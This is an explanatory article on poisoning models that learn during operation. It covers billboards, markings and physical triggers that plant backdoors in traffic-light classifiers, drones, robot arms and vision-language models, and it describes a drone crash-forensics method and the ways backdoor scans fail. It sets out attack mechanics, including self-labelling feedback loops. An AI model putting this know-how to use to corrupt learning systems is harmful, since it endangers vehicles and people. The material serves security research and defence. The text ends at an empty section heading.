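# Data poisoning through the scene: how a model that learns during operation can be gradually corrupted

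## What does it mean to poison a system that learns while it operates?

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. Most research concerns offline poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a training set before anyone trains a model on it. But engineers let some systems, such as drones, robots and cars, keep learning after release because they meet conditions their training data did not cover. In this process, called online learning, the system repeatedly updates its model from data it collects during use. An attacker can poison such a system without access to any computer by changing what its sensors record. Corruption through the data a model learns from during operation is called in-flight poisoning, a term that comes from work on drones but fits any system that learns this way.

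*FIRA*, a paper by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues on a forensic method for drone crashes, describes a military drone that tracks tanks by camera and keeps refining its recognition model from the images it takes in flight. The enemy can corrupt this model without touching the drone's software, memory or radio link, by putting a marking on its own tanks. As the drone films them, the model gradually comes to treat the marking as part of what a target looks like. When a tank without the marking appears, the drone loses track of it and hovers in place, where the enemy can capture it or shoot it down.

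To see where the attack enters, it helps to write the learning down. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, use this general form:

θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), z(t))

The letter t counts the updates. θ(t) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, just before update t. z(t) is the data item that arrives at that moment, and f is the learning procedure, which turns the old parameters and the new item into the next parameters, θ(t+1). For the drone, z(t) consists of a camera frame x(t) and a label y(t), such as "target" or "no target". A standard choice for f is gradient descent:

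θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇ℓ(θ(t), z(t))

The loss ℓ measures how badly the model fits the item z(t). Its gradient ∇ℓ with respect to the parameters points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters towards a better fit. The step size η, a small positive number, scales the move.

Suppose a toy tracker has a single parameter θ, the brightness of the vehicle on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss ℓ = ½(θ − z)², whose gradient is θ − z. If θ is 50, η is 0.1 and someone hangs a pale sheet over the vehicle so that the camera records 60, the new value is 50 − 0.1 × (50 − 60) = 51. That person has moved the model by one point without knowing anything about f or η, and the next update starts from 51.

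### When the model changes

Whether a scene can alter θ at all depends on when, if ever, the system runs f.

A frozen model never runs it after release. An attacker in the scene can still mislead such a model, but cannot poison it.

In periodic retraining, engineers collect data in the field and later train the model on them. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, simulated a car whose traffic-light classifier reached 99.57% accuracy in the town where it was trained and 65.51% in a second town. The obvious remedy is to retrain on images from the second town, but these will include whatever an attacker has put on the streets there. Patel and colleagues call this online training, although people first have to label the images, which leaves time to inspect them. Operators of industrial plants also often retrain attack detectors on operating data because the plant's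 signals shift over time, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. This shift is an example of concept drift, a change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor while the operators collect data can train the detector to miss a real attack.

Other systems update after each small batch, within a single mission. Huang and colleagues simulated drones that adjusted their weights after gathering 32 frames. *Wild Visual Navigation* (Mattamala, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a legged robot that starts with a randomly initialised network and learns to tell passable from impassable ground in less than five minutes, while a person steers it. A system can also update without changing a network's weights. *T-SiamTPN* (2025) presents a drone tracker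 that holds five templates of its target, one of which never changes. At fixed intervals, the tracker replaces the oldest of the other four with a new one if its confidence in the current detection passes a threshold. In the notation above, the templates belong to θ. The threshold is an update gate, a check that determines whether the system may learn from a new observation. An attacker in the scene can reach all these systems directly, and no person checks the data before they learn from it.

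Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. In the standard form that *WISE-ATTA* (2026) sets out, inputs arrive in batches and the model updates some of its parameters after each one. The scene can influence these updates just as directly. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) considers cloud services where many people share one adapting model, so one user's poisoned inputs can degrade the answers that other users get. Test-time adaptation is not sharply distinct from small-batch updating, and a drone that labels its own frames could count as an example of either.

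### Where the labels come from

The camera supplies x(t), but the source of y(t) determines what an attacker must arrange to make the model learn something false.

Sometimes people supply the labels. In the traffic-light study, a human labeller honestly records the colour of every light. The attacker installs electronic billboards beside some of the lights and, during the training period, shows a dog, a cat or a fish depending on the colour. The labels are all correct, but the attacker has made the picture predict the colour as well as the lamp does. Once the trained cars are on the road, the attacker swaps the pictures. So an attacker facing honest human labels needs a correlation that holds while the system learns and that the attacker can break afterwards.

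In robotics, a second sensor often supplies the labels. The legged robot of Mattamala and colleagues compares the velocity its operator commanded with the velocity it reached. A small difference means good traction and gives a score near 1, while a large difference gives a score near 0. The software then projects the robot's track back into earlier camera images and uses the patches of ground under the track as training examples. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) draws its scores from a wider set of signals, including joint motors and inertial sensors. Both works are about navigation, not security, but their design shows that teaching the model a false association would require a place where the camera and the other sensor respond to different things. A bright pattern painted on firm ground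 would earn a good score because of the ground, and the camera model would learn to associate the pattern with that score. In one of the simulated drone missions, a distance sensor supplied the labels, and the attack used this kind of mismatch.

The model can also label its own data by assigning a label to a new input, called a pseudo-label, and then learning from it as if it were true. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) counts pseudo-labelling as one of two main approaches in its field. The other, entropy minimisation, uses no explicit label. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities p over the possible classes. With two classes and natural logarithms, an even split gives 0.69 and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives 0.33. An update that lowers entropy usually strengthens the answer the model already favours, so it works much like a pseudo-label.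 *WISE-ATTA* justifies this kind of update on the grounds that many changes in conditions make a model less confident without changing the class it predicts. When the predicted class is wrong, the same update reinforces the error.

An attacker can poison a model that labels its own data in two ways. The first is to make the model misread a frame and then learn from its mistake. The second is to put a marking on a real vehicle that stays in plain view. The model labels the frame correctly, but the marking still becomes part of what it learns from. The frame passes mechanical checks as ordinary data because the image and label agree.

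### Poisoning, evasion and the attacker's goal

NIST distinguishes poisoning, which happens while a model trains, from evasion, which happens after it is deployed. A system that learns in use is in both stages at once, so the difference there is whether the attack changes the model's parameters. Evasion leaves them fixed and fools the model only on the input in front of it, as when black and white stickers on a road sign mislead a classifier. Once the stickers are removed, the model works as well as before. Poisoning changes the parameters, so the damage can appear on later inputs that the attacker never touched. A pattern that makes a self-labelling drone misread a frame is an evasion attack, and it also becomes a poisoning attack once the drone trains on that frame.

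Attackers also have different goals. General degradation, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse on inputs of every kind. A targeted error changes the output for a few chosen inputs, such as one particular vehicle. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears when a trigger is present and otherwise stays mostly hidden. The trigger is a pattern or object that the attacker wants the model to associate with a particular output. Zhang and colleagues use "targeted" differently, for an attack that drives the parameters towards a model of the attacker's choosing, whatever errors that model makes.

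Two measurements help tell these outcomes apart. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs the attacker has not altered. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the output the attacker wants. General degradation lowers clean accuracy, and routine performance monitoring usually reveals it. An effective backdoor has a high attack success rate but leaves clean accuracy nearly unchanged. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) traces this pattern to BadNets, an attack that added a small patch to a modest fraction of the training images and relabelled those images.

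An attack success rate means little without a baseline, because an unpoisoned model makes mistakes too. In the simulated vehicle-following mission of Huang and colleagues, the rate was 6.12% in flight before the poisoning and 95.92% after it, while clean accuracy stayed at 100%. These figures fit an ordinary backdoor better than the story of the tank, because a model that could no longer find unmarked tanks should also have lost clean accuracy.

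### The scene-only attacker

A scene-only attacker can change what sensors record but cannot edit stored data, labels or software, including the model's weights, the saved frames and the update gate. The attacker can place an object, paint a surface or switch the picture on a screen, and can choose when and where to do it. Huang and colleagues use a similar but somewhat wider threat model, which also includes false GPS signals and signals injected into sensors.

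The attacker can observe mostly outward behaviour. Someone near a drone can see whether it keeps following or starts to hover, but not the loss, the current parameters or which frames the system kept for learning. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* makes a similar point about cloud services, whose users normally can't see the live weights or one another's inputs.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. NIST grades knowledge from white-box, where the attacker knows the whole system, through grey-box to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing. A scene-only attacker may fall anywhere on that scale. For example, someone who has bought the same model of drone and studied its software knows a great deal but still has to act through the camera.

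According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. When a system learns from its surroundings, the same billboard gives the attacker some control over both, so the attacker's position is stronger in this respect than it sounds.

An attacker who uses a physical trigger may still have powers beyond changing the scene. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), earlier work on physical backdoors usually assumes that the attacker can tamper with the stored training set and interfere in the training itself. The attacker in *CIS-BA* can change the labels but not the images, which is almost the opposite of a scene-only attacker.

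Most theoretical work assumes an attacker with far more power than someone who can only change the scene. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) assumes an attacker who knows the entire data stream in advance, along with the algorithm and any defences, and can rewrite up to K examples in the stream. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see future data but sees the parameters after every update and can replace data items directly. The success of such attacks does not show that a person with a billboard could do the same, because there may be no arrangement of objects that produces the required data.

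A defence that stops the stronger attacker is guaranteed to stop the weaker, scene-only attacker only if the latter stays within the same budget of K examples, and cameras make this doubtful. Patel and colleagues recorded their simulated drives at 60 frames per second, so a billboard in view for ten seconds would appear in 600 frames.

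## How can an object placed in a scene teach a model something false?

A network that trains on examples learns whatever predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with the label's meaning. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it often happens without an attacker. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, mentions image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags in the pictures, and a model of product quality in sheet-metal manufacturing that relied on production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal. Such models look successful at first, but they typically fail once circumstances change slightly, according to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). An attacker who puts an object in a scene creates a shortcut on purpose and can then choose when the circumstances change.

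### How training rewards a coincidence

Take a toy classifier that tells red traffic lights from green ones. Let c be +1 for red and −1 for green. The lamp gives the model a signal of c. Beside it stands a billboard that shows one picture on red and another on green, and because it fills more of the image it gives a signal of 2c. The model multiplies the lamp's signal by a weight u and the billboard's signal by a weight v, adds the two results and answers "red" if the sum is positive. Multiplying that sum by c gives the margin, m = u + 2v, which is positive whenever the answer is right. With the usual logistic loss, ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−m)), each step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

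u ← u + ηg

v ← v + 2ηg

Here η is the step size, and g = 1/(1 + e^m) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong colour.

Suppose the model can already read lamps but has never seen the billboard, so that u = 1 and v = 0, and let η be 0.2. At the start it gives the right colour a probability of 73%. Each frame with a matching billboard then raises both weights, v twice as much as u, because the stronger signal lowers the loss more. The formula does not distinguish a cause from a coincidence. After thirteen updates u is 1.34, v is 0.68 and the model gives the right colour a probability of 94%, so any test with the billboard in place would show an improvement. If the attacker now swaps the two pictures, the margin becomes u − 2v, which is just below zero, and the model gives the wrong answer even though the lamp is in full view.

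The billboard also makes the model learn about the lamp more slowly. As the model becomes more certain, g shrinks and so do the updates. Without the billboard, the same thirteen updates would have brought u to 1.57.

In real networks, which have millions of weights and none reserved for billboards, the size of a cue is not all that matters. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well, and the networks still relied on some cues more than others, mainly simple ones such as colour. Their explanation is that far more parameter settings solve the task through a simple cue than through a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a solution that uses a simple cue. More data from the same place does not necessarily help. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes that shortcuts persist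 when the collected data share a bias, such as similar backgrounds, and an attacker in the scene can introduce a bias of that kind.

### When the coincidence ends

The later error depends on what happens to the cue. If the attacker swaps it, as with the exchanged pictures, the cue pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and the model is right only if the real feature outweighs the cue.

Removing the cue is often less harmful. If someone covers the billboard in the toy example, the margin is u = 1.34 and the model still gives the right colour a probability of 79%, more than the 73% it started with. Removal hurts a model that relied on little else. For example, a tracker might start with both weights at zero and learn a new vehicle whose bright marking gives twice the signal of its shape. Once the weights have reached 0.5 for the shape and 1 for the marking, the tracker gives the marked vehicle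 a probability of 92% and the same vehicle without its marking 62%. If the threshold for following a vehicle is 70%, the tracker loses the unmarked one. The story of the marked tanks works this way, but only if the marking appears in most of the frames the model learns from.

A model with a backdoor fails when the trigger appears, rather than when a cue is removed. For instance, an attacker might park a yellow van beside a traffic light only when it is red, so that the model learns to associate the van with a red light, and later leave the van there when the light is green. Tests on ordinary inputs, which contain neither the cue nor the trigger, can therefore show that a model relies on a removed cue, but not that it has a backdoor.

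### The billboard experiment

Patel and colleagues tested the swap in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their classifier was ResNet18, a standard image network, with three outputs for red, yellow and green. They trained it in a town with 24 traffic lights and then retrained it in a second town with 37. The poisoned data from the second town contained 12,400 images of each colour, which the car saved only within 35 metres of a light. The simulator's record of each light's true state replaced the honest human labeller. In training, the dog appeared with green, the cat with red and the fish with yellow. In the test, the cat appeared with green, the fish with red and the dog with yellow, so a model relying on the pictures would get every colour wrong.

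A control run showed that billboards do no harm by themselves. Patel and colleagues retrained the classifier on clean images of the second town and tested it with billboards in view, and it reached 98.25%. Any loss beyond that comes from what the classifier learned about the pictures. When they retrained it with billboards beside some of the lights, its accuracy under attack fell well below that figure:

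| Lights with a billboard in training | Test at those same lights | Test at all 37 lights | Test at all 37 lights, billboards moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 33.89% | same test | 35% |

Patel and colleagues chose the sites at random for each run. Their text gives three runs, while a figure caption gives five.

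Billboards at three traffic lights, 8% of the town's total, lowered the classifier's accuracy at those lights by 21 percentage points. The classifier also used the shortcut at intersections that had no billboard during training, and moving the billboards made almost no difference. The choice of picture didn't matter much either. With a different set of designs at 18 lights, accuracy dropped from 99.28% to 64%.

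Increasing the number of lights with billboards from 18 to 37 did more damage than increasing it from 3 to 18. A likely reason is that the classifier has to use the lamp when a light has no billboard. Once every light has one, no training image requires the lamp. Even then, the classifier was right about a third of the time. Random guessing among three colours would score the same, but a classifier that relied only on the billboard pictures would have scored zero. In some images, the lamp must still have determined the answer, or the billboard was out of view.

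Engineers who adapt a network to new conditions often retrain only its last layers, so Patel and colleagues repeated the attack with 18 poisoned lights while freezing part of the network. Accuracy at the poisoned lights was 73.66% when they retrained 21% of the parameters, 65.66% when they retrained 42%, and 62.41% when they retrained all of them. Freezing 79% of the parameters therefore kept accuracy about 11 points higher than retraining the whole network, but most of the damage remained.

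These results show that a scene can poison a model even when the labeller makes no mistakes. The retraining used a finished dataset, so the results do not measure gradual corruption, or how the error would grow from one update to the next in a car that learned as it drove. The effect of a blank billboard is also unknown, because the only reported tests used swapped pictures. A real attacker would need to control billboards at real intersections, change their pictures in step with the lights while the cars gather data, and have access to the same or similar billboards again once the retrained model is on the road.

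### Do physical triggers survive changes of angle, distance and light?

A simulated billboard always looks clean and well lit. Researchers have mostly used backdoors to study whether real objects work as reliably, and in the experiments below the attacker always planted the backdoor before deployment. Most of these attackers falsified labels or recorded actions, and some controlled the entire training process. The results support the claim that a camera can pick up a physical trigger well enough to set off a backdoor, but the experiments did not test whether someone in the scene could have planted the backdoor.

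*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) was the first detailed study, and it tested face recognition. The researchers took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They labelled photographs of people wearing one of the objects as a single target person and mixed them into the training data. When these photographs made up a quarter of the data, six of the objects caused one common network to identify the wearer as the target 98% to 100% of the time, compared with 10%, the chance level for ten people, when there was no object. The network still identified people without the object correctly at least 98% of the time. The attack also worked on photographs with blur, compression or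 camera noise, especially with the larger objects.

The attack succeeded only 69% of the time with earrings because of their position. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, success rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face reduced success from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana off reduced it from 98% to 72%. They had retrained only the last two layers of networks already trained on faces, so the frozen layers probably passed on little information about the edges of the picture. Billboards beside a traffic light worked even though they were nowhere near the lamp, but they too did less damage when most of the network was frozen. The position an object needs therefore depends on what the model already attends to and how much of the model is still learning.

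A year later, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, showed that a trigger can be fragile when it always looks the same in training. They put a three-by-three-pixel square in one corner of small images. Shifting it by two or three pixels at test time cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%, and darkening it also weakened the attack sharply. When they randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, the attack succeeded every time on flipped and shrunken test images. It also worked on a handful of printed pictures photographed from near and far, on which the original version failed. The printed test was too small to give a success rate, but later work with real objects supports the same conclusion.

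Much of that work concerns object detectors, which have to find things in a picture as well as name them. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports tests at distances of one to five metres and angles from 15 to 165 degrees. Fixed printed patterns lost much of their effect as the camera moved, while a real basketball kept more of its effect after training on varied images of basketballs. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a trigger's apparent size, which depends on distance. They trained a detector with a trigger 50 pixels wide pasted over part of the image. The trigger worked 87% of the time at that size, less than 10% of the time when shrunk to 10 pixels, and about 70% of the time when enlarged to 100 pixels. To make the trigger work across sizes, they photographed a mug from many sides and pasted it into the training images at random sizes and positions. They controlled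 the whole training process and poisoned 30% or 70% of the data, depending on the goal.

With enough variety in training, attack success rates on real footage can be very high. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), which used natural objects as triggers to make detectors overlook things, reports rates of about 100% in most scenes across up to 19 videos, including shots from far away and from extreme angles. In *CIS-BA* the trigger is an arrangement rather than an object, namely a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker altered the labels of 1,779 training images (1.5% of the set) that already showed this arrangement. The attack then succeeded more than 98% of the time in six phone videos where the light, viewing angle and distance (1 to 17 metres) varied, and more than 95% of the time in three others where the pose and some of the people and umbrellas changed. The rate may have stayed high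 because a geometric relation changes less with the light than a colour or texture does.

Distance still limits these attacks. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, painted a heart on traffic signs in fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. They trained two detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to misread signs with a visible heart. In 104 real photographs taken from five metres away, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on every model. Beyond 20 metres, the success rate fell steeply because the sign became too small in the image. Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since a car acts on a sign when it is close. A model that learns as it approaches the sign would learn the association only from the nearer frames.

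### Triggers for robots

The evidence for robots is more mixed. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on five models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. Two earlier methods, which use visible objects as triggers, made the real arm fail in 36% to 76% of triggered runs, compared with mostly 80% to 89% in simulation. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to changes in light, viewpoint, background and the placement of the object. Their own trigger, a slightly unusual starting position of the arm, does not rely on the camera and caused failure in about 90% to 98% of the runs.

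The comparison favours the paper's own method, but the figures for visible objects may also overstate how well those attacks work. Any failed task counted as a successful attack, and the poisoned arms also failed in 5% to 25% of runs without a trigger. In the weakest case, the arm failed in 35.8% of runs with the object in view and in 13% without it.

Visible objects did better in a trial on two commercial industrial arms. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used ordinary workshop items as triggers, placed at the edge of the work area in view of an overhead camera. They altered 5 recorded demonstrations, 10% of the total, so that the arm dropped a part in mid-lift whenever the item was present. The attack worked in 8 to 10 of 10 runs, depending on the arm and the task, and the arms completed their normal tasks in 8 to 10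 of 10 runs without the item. Ten runs are too few to distinguish 80% from 100%, but they show that visible triggers can work on real machines. An overhead camera probably sees the item at much the same size and angle every time, so the attacker would avoid the problems that Liu and colleagues had to solve. This consistent view also makes the item easier to mask at run time, and masking stopped most of the attacks in a small test.

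An attacker who can only move objects could not have altered those demonstrations. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, point out that most earlier attacks on robot policies similarly require the attacker to insert dangerous movements into the dataset or gain access to the robot's training environment.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the second kind, in which the attacker supplies the simulator where a robot learns by trial and error. Whenever the trigger is present and the robot does anything other than what the attacker wants, the simulator replaces its next few moves with random ones. Random moves usually earn little reward, so the robot learns that the attacker's action is the better choice. The backdoor carried over to a real Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot.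 When the Turtlebot met the trigger, it accelerated into a crossing and hit another robot. The attacker poisons the robot's experience by changing how the world responds to it, without altering its rewards. That is closer to what someone in the scene might do, but it requires control of the simulator's code.

### What honest labels change

False labels give an attacker access and also make the trigger easier to teach. If someone labels a photograph of Anna in sunglasses as Ben, nothing about her face supports that label, so the model can lower its loss only by relying on the sunglasses. If the photograph is labelled Anna, the model can rely on her face and gains little from the sunglasses. In the toy example, g produces this effect because it shrinks as the lamp alone becomes sufficient. The near-perfect rates in the studies of faces, signs and detectors therefore probably overstate what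 an attacker could achieve when the labels are correct. Of the experiments in this section, only the billboard experiment kept the labels correct.

A system that learns in operation could give back some of that advantage. A drone or car that films an object for several minutes records it near and far, from several sides and in changing light, and so collects the variety that Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had to generate. If it labels its own frames, as some learning drones do, it can also supply the false label.

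## What happened when learning drones were poisoned in flight?

Huang and colleagues simulated drones that learned from their own camera frames, and poisoned their learning by placing visual triggers in the scene. They did this to produce crashes for testing FIRA, a method for determining after a crash whether online learning caused it. The attacks therefore take up little of the paper, but they show how a model can learn something false without anyone tampering with its data directly.

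### The four missions

The drones flew in Gazebo, a program that simulates a vehicle's motion, sensors and surroundings. They ran real open-source autopilot software, two versions each of PX4 and ArduPilot. The part that learned was MobileNetV2, an image network small enough to run on a drone's onboard computer. For each mission, the researchers flew the drone by hand, collected 600 to 1,000 camera frames and trained the network on them. The drone then flew by itself, labelling new frames and updating the network's weights after every 32. Test runs confirmed that the drones could complete their missions while learning.

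In target following, the task in the marked-tanks story, the drone has to keep a vehicle in view. In obstacle avoidance, the network detects whether the path is clear. In local navigation, it recognises a road, a petrol station or a house, which the drone uses to locate itself. In automatic landing, it sorts frames into ten categories, one of them for frames with no landing pad in view.

### How a correct sensor can supply a false label

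During obstacle avoidance, the software labelled camera frames using a distance sensor. The attacker put triggers on obstacles below the drone's flight path. The sensor correctly measured the path as safe, and the software attached that label to a frame showing an obstacle with a trigger on it. Both sensors worked properly, but the distance sensor measured only the path while the camera also captured what was below it, and the software treated the two as describing the same thing.

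After training on enough such frames, the network associates the trigger with a clear path. If the attacker later puts the trigger on an obstacle at the drone's height, the network may classify the path as clear, causing the drone to fly into the obstacle.

### How a model confirms its own mistake

In the other three missions, the network's own classification of a frame became the label. The attacker put triggers near real landing pads and combined them with real targets and landmarks, so the labels were correct at first. Training on correct labels does little to teach a model a trigger, so it is not obvious why this attack should work.

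A toy landing model shows how it can. For each frame, the model computes a score s, which starts at −2 and increases by u if a pad is in view and by 2v if the attacker's marking is in view. The model assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to a pad being present, and reports a pad if s is positive. At the start u = 3 and v = 0, so this probability is 73% for a frame with a pad and 12% for bare ground. The model learns from its own answers by the same rule as the toy traffic-light classifier, with a step size of 0.4, and only u and v change.

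Suppose every frame shows the pad with the marking beside it. The model correctly reports a pad each time, and each update raises both weights by a little less than the one before. After 15 updates the marking contributes 1.99 to the sum, just too little to outweigh the −2, so the model would still label the marking on bare ground "no pad". After the sixteenth update the marking contributes 2.03, and the model would label the marking alone "pad".

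From then on, a frame of the marking on bare ground adds to the poisoning instead of undoing it. After ten updates, the model would have labelled one such frame "no pad", which would have cut the marking's contribution from 1.69 to 1.02 and undone more than six frames of poisoning. After sixteen, it labels the same frame "pad", and the contribution rises from 2.03 to 2.82. The change is large because the model had low confidence in its label. The attacker no longer needs a real pad, since the model now produces the false labels and each one makes the next more certain.

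*Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) describes the later stage of this process. Once a trigger strongly predicts a label, a model that labels its own data will most likely assign that label whenever the trigger appears. Heavily altering the images before the model labels them makes this less likely. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) shows that an attacker does not always need labels. The networks learned to represent images from unlabelled pictures, and adding a trigger patch to a small fraction of those pictures planted a backdoor while performance on clean images stayed good. But that attacker edited the pictures directly, which someone in the scene cannot do.

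It is unclear how far the simulated drones went through this loop. Huang and colleagues measured the networks before and after the poisoning, but do not report how many frames were poisoned or how many updates took place in between. The networks may have learned mostly from correctly labelled frames or mostly from their own errors.

### What the poisoning did to the networks

The clearest figures come from one version of PX4, for which the researchers compared the networks in flight before and after the attack. These are the results when they transferred all the updated weights they were monitoring:

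| Mission | Clean accuracy before poisoning | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before poisoning | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | 98.80% | 83.90% | 0.00% | 82.00% |
| Obstacle avoidance | 98.39% | 92.60% | 3.40% | 61.05% |
| Local navigation | 99.10% | 75.00% | 0.00% | 56.25% |
| Target following | 100.00% | 100.00% | 6.12% | 95.92% |

The triggers had almost no effect on networks that had not learned from them, so the later errors came from learning rather than from images that would confuse any network. The attack success rate was 0% in all four missions before take-off. Ordinary learning in flight, before any attack, raised it to 3.40% in one mission and 6.12% in another. The test sets were probably small, since the percentages for target following fit a set of 98 images, with 6 errors before the poisoning and 94 after it.

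Only the target-following network kept its accuracy on images without a trigger. The landing network lost about 15 percentage points, the obstacle network 6 and the navigation network 24. An attacker who wants a hidden backdoor would count this as a partial failure, since the navigation network now misread a quarter of the ordinary images. The paper does not explain the losses. A likely cause for the obstacle network is that the poisoned frames showed real obstacles labelled "clear", which taught it something false about obstacles as well as about triggers. The landing and navigation networks may have gone on to learn from their own errors on frames without a trigger.

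The obstacle attack, whose labels were false from the beginning, did worse than the landing and target-following attacks, whose labels started out correct. This is only weak evidence against the idea that false labels make a trigger easier to teach, because the missions also differed in their scenes, their number of categories, and perhaps how many poisoned frames each network learned from.

As the researchers describe it, the target-following attack also differs from the tank story because it taught the network to mistake the trigger itself for a target. A drone with that backdoor might follow a marked decoy and lose the tank. The paper's tables don't confirm this description, because one lists the error as category 1 read as category 0 and another lists the reverse.

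### Why a lost drone leaves investigators with the wrong model

Anyone with labelled test images and a current copy of the network would easily notice a fall from 99% to 75%. The ground station has the images, but the current network is on the drone. If the drone burns, sinks or is captured, investigators have only the version it took off with. In the simulated missions, that version scored between 96% and 100% on clean images and never responded to the trigger, so an investigator who examined it would find nothing wrong.

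The radio link is too slow for the obvious remedy, which is to transmit the network as it changes. Long-range drone radios carry roughly 0.25 to 5 megabits per second. One large layer of MobileNetV2 has 960 output channels with 1,440 weights each, and at four bytes per weight that makes 5.53 megabytes, or 44 megabits. Sending this layer once would take nine seconds on the fastest of these links and three minutes on the slowest. The link must also carry position, speed and motor data, and it lacks the capacity for the camera frames the network learned from.

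### How FIRA reconstructs a crash

Before the flight, FIRA builds a causal graph, a map of which parts of the drone can influence which others. An autopilot has hundreds of modules, which communicate mostly by publishing messages on named topics that other modules subscribe to. FIRA takes apart the compiled program to find the functions that publish or subscribe, and doesn't need the source code. It then draws an arrow from each sender to the topic and from the topic to each receiver. On the four autopilot versions, it identified between 400 and 609 modules, never more than five above the true number.

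The same graph also has to include the network, but giving each neuron its own node would require millions of arrows. FIRA therefore treats each output channel of a layer as one group, on the grounds that the neurons in a channel respond to related visual features. It uses test images to calculate how much each group contributes to each output category, and ranks the groups by that score. Arrows run from the camera module to the first layer of the network, and from the last layer to the modules that steer the drone.

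During the flight, FIRA decides what to send. Each module gets a weight w, which is its number of connections divided by that of the best-connected module. The module that handles the radio protocol has 92 connections, the one that handles commands 20 and the battery module 2, so the last two get weights of 0.217 and 0.022. The time between transmissions is

T = B × T₀ / (w × (1 + ΔD))

where T₀ is the module's normal interval, ΔD is the rate at which its readings are changing and B is the available bandwidth. With equal normal intervals and steady readings, the battery module reports a tenth as often as the command module. As printed, the formula also makes the drone report less often when more bandwidth is available, which is presumably a slip.

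FIRA uses the bandwidth left over from telemetry to send the network's weights. It sends the highest-ranked groups first and favours the deeper layers, which respond to more complex features. In three of the missions, the lowest bandwidth setting was 0.1 megabits per second, which was enough to send 70 to 72 of the 960 groups in the researchers' tests. They report that this transfer took 1.8 seconds on average. But by their figures for group size, 70 groups come to about 3.2 megabits, which would take 32 seconds at that speed unless the software compresses the weights or leaves some out. The difference matters to investigators because a slow transfer could leave the ground station's copy several updates behind when the drone crashes.

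After the crash, FIRA searches the telemetry for the moment when motor power crossed a set threshold. It then traces the graph backwards from the motors to the modules that sent them messages shortly before, then to the modules that sent messages to those, and drops any path with no activity in that time. The chains in the 48 cases ran through eight modules on average. A typical chain led from the camera through the network, then through the attitude and rotation controllers to the motors.

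If the network is part of the chain, investigators rebuild it by taking the last groups of weights that arrived before the accident and writing them into the version the drone took off with. The result is a hybrid of mostly old weights and a few current ones, so it only partly matches the network on the drone. The triggers succeeded 11% to 24% of the time in the hybrids, compared with 56% to 96% when all the groups were transferred. The hybrids also look less damaged on clean images, where the navigation network scored 92% to 95% as a hybrid and 75% with all the groups transferred.

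### How the backdoor scan works

Huang and colleagues checked the rebuilt network for poisoning with an existing backdoor scan, *ABS*, although FIRA could use other scans. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) designed *ABS* for networks that people download from strangers. It requires the network and at least one clean image for each category, but no knowledge of the trigger.

ABS varies the activation of one neuron at a time while holding the other neurons in its layer fixed. With most neurons, the effect on the output depends on the image. A neuron that carries a backdoor raises the same output category far above the rest whatever the image shows, because the attacker wanted the trigger to work on any image. ABS picks the ten most suspicious neurons and, for each one, searches for a small visual pattern that would drive it to the level that has this effect. It then stamps the pattern on clean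 images and measures the share that switch to the suspected category. Across 177 backdoored networks, that share ranged from 77% to 100%.

This procedure assumes that a single neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor and that the trigger works on almost any image. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) found the first assumption doubtful. They report that ABS missed an ordinary backdoor that worked nearly 100% of the time after the attacker had poisoned 11% of the training data. ABS also failed when the attacker allowed only small changes to the network's weights. One would expect small changes in a network that learns a little at a time, so this second failure bears directly on drones.

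### How many crashes FIRA explained

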